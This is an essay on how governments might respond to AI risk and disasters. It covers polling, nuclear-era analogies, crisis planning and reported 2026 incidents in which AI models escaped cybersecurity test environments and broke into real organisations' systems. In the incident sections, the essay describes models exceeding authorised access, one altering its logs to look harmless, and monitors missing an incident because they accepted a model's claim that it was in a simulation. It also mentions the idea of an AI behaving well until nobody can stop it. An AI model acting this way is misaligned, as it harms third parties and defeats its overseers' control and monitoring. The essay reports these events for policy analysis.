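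The politics may matter more than the bills' wording. The first FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, had sponsors from both parties. The think tank FAI reports that it would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. The revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with Lori Trahan, has not formally joined it. The SAFE draft has one Republican backer. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump could veto anything they pass.

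### What the public would accept

Polls suggest that many voters want more caution than their governments have shown. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll for their own publication, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults. Of those surveyed, 64 per cent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it, while 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development.

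These answers do not measure how much risk voters would accept. One voter may want a slowdown because she thinks the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent, and another because he thinks it is 1 per cent and finds that too high. Voters who want AI "proven safe" may still accept more than a minimal risk, since people drive cars that nobody has proved safe. The sponsors' views may also have influenced the wording, and a poll that first listed possible cures for disease might get a different result.

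A better survey would describe the same benefits to everyone, give each group a different probability of catastrophe, and test where support collapsed. It might not find a clear limit, though. If voters respond to extinction as people responded to arsenic in Sunstein and Zeckhauser's experiment, the idea of extinction will affect them far more than whether its probability is 1 or 10 per cent.

### Ordering a strike and permitting a model

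If leaders treat the risk from AI as they treated nuclear risk, they will probably accept a good deal of it. Bundy's sentence concerns a decision that would bring a bomb down on a city. A president who permits a new AI model is allowing only some chance of a catastrophe, as Kennedy did when he blockaded Cuba. Bundy's sentence therefore gives little support to the idea that leaders will eventually refuse to let companies risk their citizens' lives.

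A company decides to train an AI model, and the government's part may be only that it failed to intervene. This makes the risk easier for the president to tolerate, because the president never gives an order accepting it. The MONITOR Act would change that by requiring an official to approve each advanced model. That official would have to defend the decision if something went wrong, and might become much more cautious. But they would also face pressure from companies, investors and the military to approve.

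A first strike would have given a president little to enjoy afterwards, while AI may bring faster growth, new medicines and military advantages. Some of these will arrive while he is still in office. If Hubinger's 10 per cent risk over a decade is spread evenly, a president has about a 96 per cent chance of finishing a four-year term before any catastrophe. Like nuclear deterrence in Rendall's account, AI brings benefits early and leaves much of the danger for later.

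A president who decides against a first strike removes the risk that the strike would have created, but if he stops American AI companies, Chinese ones may continue. If each country's companies have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe, the chance that at least one country's companies do so is 9.75 per cent, and stopping the American companies reduces it only to 5 per cent. The benefit could be larger if Chinese companies slowed down without American competition, or smaller if they took the lead and were less careful.

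In another respect, AI should worry leaders more than a rival's missiles do, because an AI that escaped human control could kill people in the country that built it, even if that country had won the race. A leader who believed this would have reason to want both countries to slow down, just as Bundy thought a lead in warheads was worth little to either superpower. But if leaders think the risk of extinction is a hoax, they will see only the disadvantage of giving up a lead. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes analysts who see AI as a shared risk for the two countries but expect competition to get in the way.

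Cold War presidents could see what nuclear weapons did from photographs of Hiroshima and from test explosions, and in yearly briefings their own officials estimated how many Americans a nuclear war would kill. AI has not caused a comparable disaster, and the best-known estimates of its risk come from company employees, academics and forecasters whom a president can dismiss as gloomy or self-interested. No government has published an estimate of its own that a president would have to respond to.

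## How would governments respond to a rare AI disaster?

No government has yet had to respond to an AI accident that killed thousands of people. In the summer of 2026, several developers discovered that their models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Nobody died, but officials in the United States and Europe had to decide how to respond.

### The break-ins of 2026

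OpenAI disclosed the best-known case on 21 July. It had been testing how well several of its models, with fewer safeguards than the public versions, could attack computer systems. The models got out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model was mainly responsible, and the models also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own network. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the models reached Hugging Face's servers, but on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

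Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations. The company found a fourth case in August. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had left them connected. Meta reported a similar case.

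The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran security exercises 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, a model acted against real people or organisations without authorisation. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. It found no resulting harm, but in several cases only because an alert person had prevented it. The institute exists to discover this kind of behaviour before the public encounters it, and it had deliberately given the models internet access.

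### What officials did

OpenAI responded more drastically in public than any government did. It paused one stage of training on the models it planned to release next, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

The incident prompted new calls to restrict AI within two days (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake*, 2026), but official investigations took longer. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. In mid-October, about twelve weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies (Curi, *The FTC is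 demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

The FTC protects consumers from unfair or deceptive business practices. Its demands to each company ran to 50 pages and covered marketing and privacy policies as well as security incidents. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Anthropic also expected to face more government scrutiny than its rivals, and Curi thinks the FTC's attention to the company appears to confirm that. If so, the safety incidents explain only part of the FTC's response.

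The European Union already had a law for this purpose, and its AI Office gained the power to enforce it in August. By mid-October, the office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, outside testing and monitoring because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026)). The Commission was also investigating a claim that thousands of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had taken over a German website in May (The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover of a German website* (2026)).

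Lawyers disagree about how far the law reaches, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Companies must report "serious incidents", but it is not entirely clear how serious an incident has to be. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that future incidents may fall outside the rule. OpenAI had filed no formal report on another recently discovered incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

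These responses reveal very little about what would happen after a disaster. No families were bereaved, and no head of government had to explain why he had let thousands of people die. Subpoenas and information requests also require a country to give up almost nothing, whereas banning a useful technology means losing its benefits. At most, the events of 2026 suggest that officials begin with the powers they already have, even those meant for policing misleading advertisements.

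### A system that saves more people than it kills

Suppose hospitals use an AI system that saves 5,000 lives a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people, and the accident happens in the first year. Before the accident, the system's expected toll was 100 deaths a year (0.01 × 10,000), so on average it would save 4,900 more people a year than it killed. A planner who compared only expected deaths would have kept it running unless the chance of an accident rose above 50 per cent a year.

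An accident so soon is a reason to doubt the 1 per cent figure, so the planner should update his calculation. Suppose he had allowed a 5 per cent chance that the true risk was 20 per cent a year. After the accident, that chance rises to 51 per cent, and his overall estimate rises from about 2 per cent a year to about 11 per cent. The expected toll is now roughly 1,070 deaths a year, still far below 5,000.

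He might still support a pause. If engineers could remove the fault completely in three months, about 1,250 patients whom the system would have saved would die during the pause, which would also avoid about 270 expected deaths from another accident. The repair would make up the difference within a year of the restart. He would find a permanent ban much harder to accept, since after two years it would have caused as many deaths as the accident.

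A political leader faces 10,000 victims whose names are in the newspapers. Most of the 5,000 people the system saves each year don't know it saved them, and if they died because of a ban, few of their relatives would know the ban was the cause.

### Three forecasts

One forecast is that a visible disaster would lead to sweeping bans. Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran described how this can happen in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). A vivid event makes a danger seem common, people repeat the alarm, and politicians compete to show concern. Their examples include Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York state built beside a chemical dump. They thought the public reaction there went well beyond the evidence of harm, and it helped produce a costly national law on toxic waste.

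*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, gives reasons to expect a brief reaction and weak rules. It describes an "issue-attention cycle" in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, demands a solution, slowly realises what it would cost, and loses interest.

A government might also take more control of the technology without slowing it down. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American government expanded in wars and depressions and afterwards gave back only some of its new powers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028 and would hurry to stay ahead of China.

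Applied to the hospital system, the forecasts look like this:

| Forecast | The day after the accident | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeping ban | The government orders hospitals to switch the system off and suspends others like it | The ban is permanent, and about 5,000 people a year die whom the system would have saved |
| Brief reaction | The government suspends the system and promises an inquiry | Hospitals use it again under a new reporting rule, and the risk is much the same |
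| State control | Officials move into the company, and the system keeps running under their supervision | The government decides who may use the system, and development continues |

Only Aschenbrenner was writing about AI, and he expected governments to react to AI's capabilities, whether or not it had caused an accident. Each forecast has a precedent among past disasters. Germany closed its reactors after Fukushima. The United States did little to prepare for another pandemic after COVID-19, but it built a large new security department after September 11. The forecasts are therefore most useful as descriptions of what can happen under different conditions.

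### What would change the outcome

A ban is much easier to defend if hospitals have an alternative. Suppose an older system with no risk of a large accident could save 4,000 of the 5,000 people. Giving up the new system would then result in 1,000 more deaths a year, slightly fewer than the expected toll of 1,070 after the accident. Even the planner would narrowly favor the ban, so he and a frightened leader would agree.

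Leaders also need to know what caused the accident, and they may not find out for months. In July 2026 Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation. By September it had concluded instead that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. A government that acted on the July account would have tightened the test set-up and left the models alone. Automatic monitors may make the same mistake. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old records, they missed the most worrying incident because they accepted the model's claim that nothing was real.

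If investigators trace the hospital accident to one faulty update, the most likely result is a repair, as with the Boeing 737 MAX. If they can't explain it, or they find that every system of this type could fail the same way, leaders will have more reason to ban the whole type. But uncertainty also helps a company that wants to blame the hospitals, and the argument could drag on until the public loses interest.

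A country's economic dependence on the system grows with time, which makes a ban harder. At first, switching the system off would cause about 14 more deaths a day. Ten years later, hospitals may no longer employ the people who used to do the work, and the number of deaths could be much higher. At a 1 per cent yearly risk, there is a 90 per cent chance that the first ten years pass without an accident. A rare disaster will therefore probably happen when the country can no longer easily do without the system. A disaster is more likely to lead to a ban if it happens early.

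Rivalry between countries would also affect how governments respond. A president who believes that China will keep using similar systems may prefer to take control of the American ones. If the accident happened in China, he might blame Chinese engineers, much as Western governments blamed the Soviet design of the Chernobyl reactor. The two governments would be most likely to agree to slow down after an accident that both thought could easily have happened to them.

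### Warning shots

People who worry about AI often hope for a "warning shot", an event alarming enough to make governments act but small enough to survive. OpenAI used the term for its own incident, calling it a warning for the company and the world. OpenAI said current models were already capable enough for people to lose control of them.

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), AI forecasting researcher Matthew Barnett expected society to give AI close to the attention it deserved. He rejected the common assumption that society would notice the danger too late or do little about it.

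Others doubt that people will recognise a warning. In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that each milestone people once called alarming had seemed trivial or easy to explain when it arrived. One of his examples was an OpenAI model that bypassed the limits of a security test, two years before the Hugging Face break-in. The reports from 2026 partly support his argument. In May, OpenAI's staff saw a model reach the internet without permission, and the company continued its tests until July. But it did then stop some of its training, at significant cost, so at least one organisation took the warning seriously.

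People can also draw the wrong lesson from a warning. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined a series of accidents with driverless vehicles and military drones. Engineers find that the machines made errors of judgement and that smarter machines make fewer of them, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. But a capable AI with harmful goals would have good reason to behave well until nobody could stop it, so an improving safety record would not show that it was safe.

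The models in the 2026 incidents fit this story only loosely. Anthropic found that they were trying to finish their assigned exercises and had not hidden what they did, although in AISI's tests one model altered its earlier activity to look harmless. But the incidents show how easily people can settle for a narrower lesson. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. That fault is easy to fix, but fixing it would not make the models less reckless. Anthropic says that secure test environments are only one layer of protection.

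Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks governments should mostly wait before regulating AI. In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that government, "especially in a democratic society, is sort of meant to be reactive", responding to the public's impulses. He fears that early rules would lock in a focus on the wrong problem, because nobody yet knows what form advanced AI will take or how companies will make money from it. He also expects too much regulation of the wrong kind, as therapists, screenwriters and teachers' unions use the law to protect their jobs. If he is right, these groups may influence the rules passed after a disaster more than the disaster's cause does.

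Waiting makes sense for dangers that a country can survive and learn from, but not for a disaster that destroys the government. In the hospital example, waiting would lead to 10,000 deaths, and the government could then order a repair. Ball accepts exceptions for well-understood threats such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and for rules that would help in almost any future, such as requiring companies to publish their safety measures. He also told Wiblin that White House conversations about catastrophic risks often came down to what officials were "willing to silently tolerate", which sounds much more like McNamara's planners than Bundy's political leader.

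### Deciding in advance

Governments could make some of these decisions before an accident, while nobody is frightened or looking for someone to blame. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this without estimating how likely each disaster is, in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They point out that Britain's national security risk assessment leaves out dangers that officials think less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year, and new risks more than two years away. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but its plans did not allow for a virus that spread through people with no symptoms.

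Their method starts with 28 varied imagined crises, covering loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. It then lists 65 abilities a government might need, such as cutting off a model's computing power. For each crisis, assessors ask whether an ability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rate how well it would work and what harm it might do to others.

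The team tried this on 13 of the 65 abilities and judged that governments would have to prepare all but one in advance. Some crises involving loss of control required 12 of the 13 at once. If each of the 12 had a 90 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 worked would be only 28 per cent.

Mengesha and colleagues also compared several rules for setting priorities. One favoured abilities that help in many crises without doing much damage, and another counted only the worst cases. Most rules put coordination between institutions and countries near the top. A planner and a political leader could therefore agree to name a lead agency for each kind of crisis, even if they disagreed about acceptable losses. But when the team counted only abilities that could decide the outcome, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of the crises, while containing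 a model already in use qualified in 32 per cent. Companies and users would also fight containment harder than any other measure.

These results are very tentative. The researchers rated the abilities themselves, with at most two ratings for each case, and say they aren't firmly committed to the rankings. The method leaves out probabilities but still depends on judgement, because whoever chooses the 28 crises decides what the government prepares for. An older American planning exercise used 15 scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, which skewed its list of priorities. The method identifies what a government should be able to do, but not when it should act.

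Agreed thresholds are meant to settle that. In 2024, Holden Karnofsky set out "if-then commitments" for the Carnegie Endowment, under which both governments and developers would tie specific measures to capability thresholds. OpenAI adopted a simple version internally after its incident. When the most serious kind of alert sounds, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In June, by contrast, the people on call could let the test continue.

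A government could write a similar rule for the hospital system. The rule might automatically suspend the system for 30 days after any accident that killed more than 100 people, and require health officials to publish weekly estimates of how many patients were dying because of the suspension. A 30-day suspension would lead to about 410 deaths. The leader could act at once, and the public would see the planner's figures before anyone proposed a permanent ban.

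Thresholds also have weaknesses. People can argue about where to set one and whether an event has crossed it, and a company that expects its rivals to carry on has a reason to deny that one was crossed. No incident in 2026, including the one OpenAI considered a warning, would have triggered a rule based on deaths. Mengesha and colleagues add that developers' thresholds require action only from developers. New laws require companies to report serious incidents to the state, but a report achieves little if nobody in government can check it or stop the model.

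Stopping a model may require emergency powers. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 gives presidents authority over industry, and Joe Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make AI developers report on their most powerful models. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Congress did not design the Act to let presidents order companies to shut down an AI system that has spread across rented computers in several countries. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft in December 2026, would allow emergency orders to halt AI systems.

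A government might abuse emergency powers or keep them after the emergency ends. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and it was still in force 45 years later. A power to seize computing centres might help stop an AI that was out of control, but a president could also use it to take control of other people's AI. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI recommends "radical optionality", which means building up the government's options without committing it to early rules (Future of Life Institute's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*). This includes reporting by companies, testing of models, security standards and hiring more technical staff. These measures are cheaper and less dangerous than broad emergency powers, but someone would still need the authority to switch the system off after an accident.

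Governments have begun to rehearse for AI emergencies. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, talked through an imagined AI security incident with more than 50 experts from government and industry. Britain's 2026 assessment of its readiness for emergencies covered 23 areas, and for the first time a separate team tried to find weaknesses in the results. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment is the only current British process that could prepare for a sudden AI crisis, but no department is responsible for working out what such a crisis would require.

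Rehearsing a disaster helps only if governments fix the problems they find. From January to August 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated a new influenza virus spreading from China and killing 586,000 Americans. Officials discovered that they did not know which agency was in charge or where the money would come from. They had fixed little of this when COVID-19 arrived a few months later.
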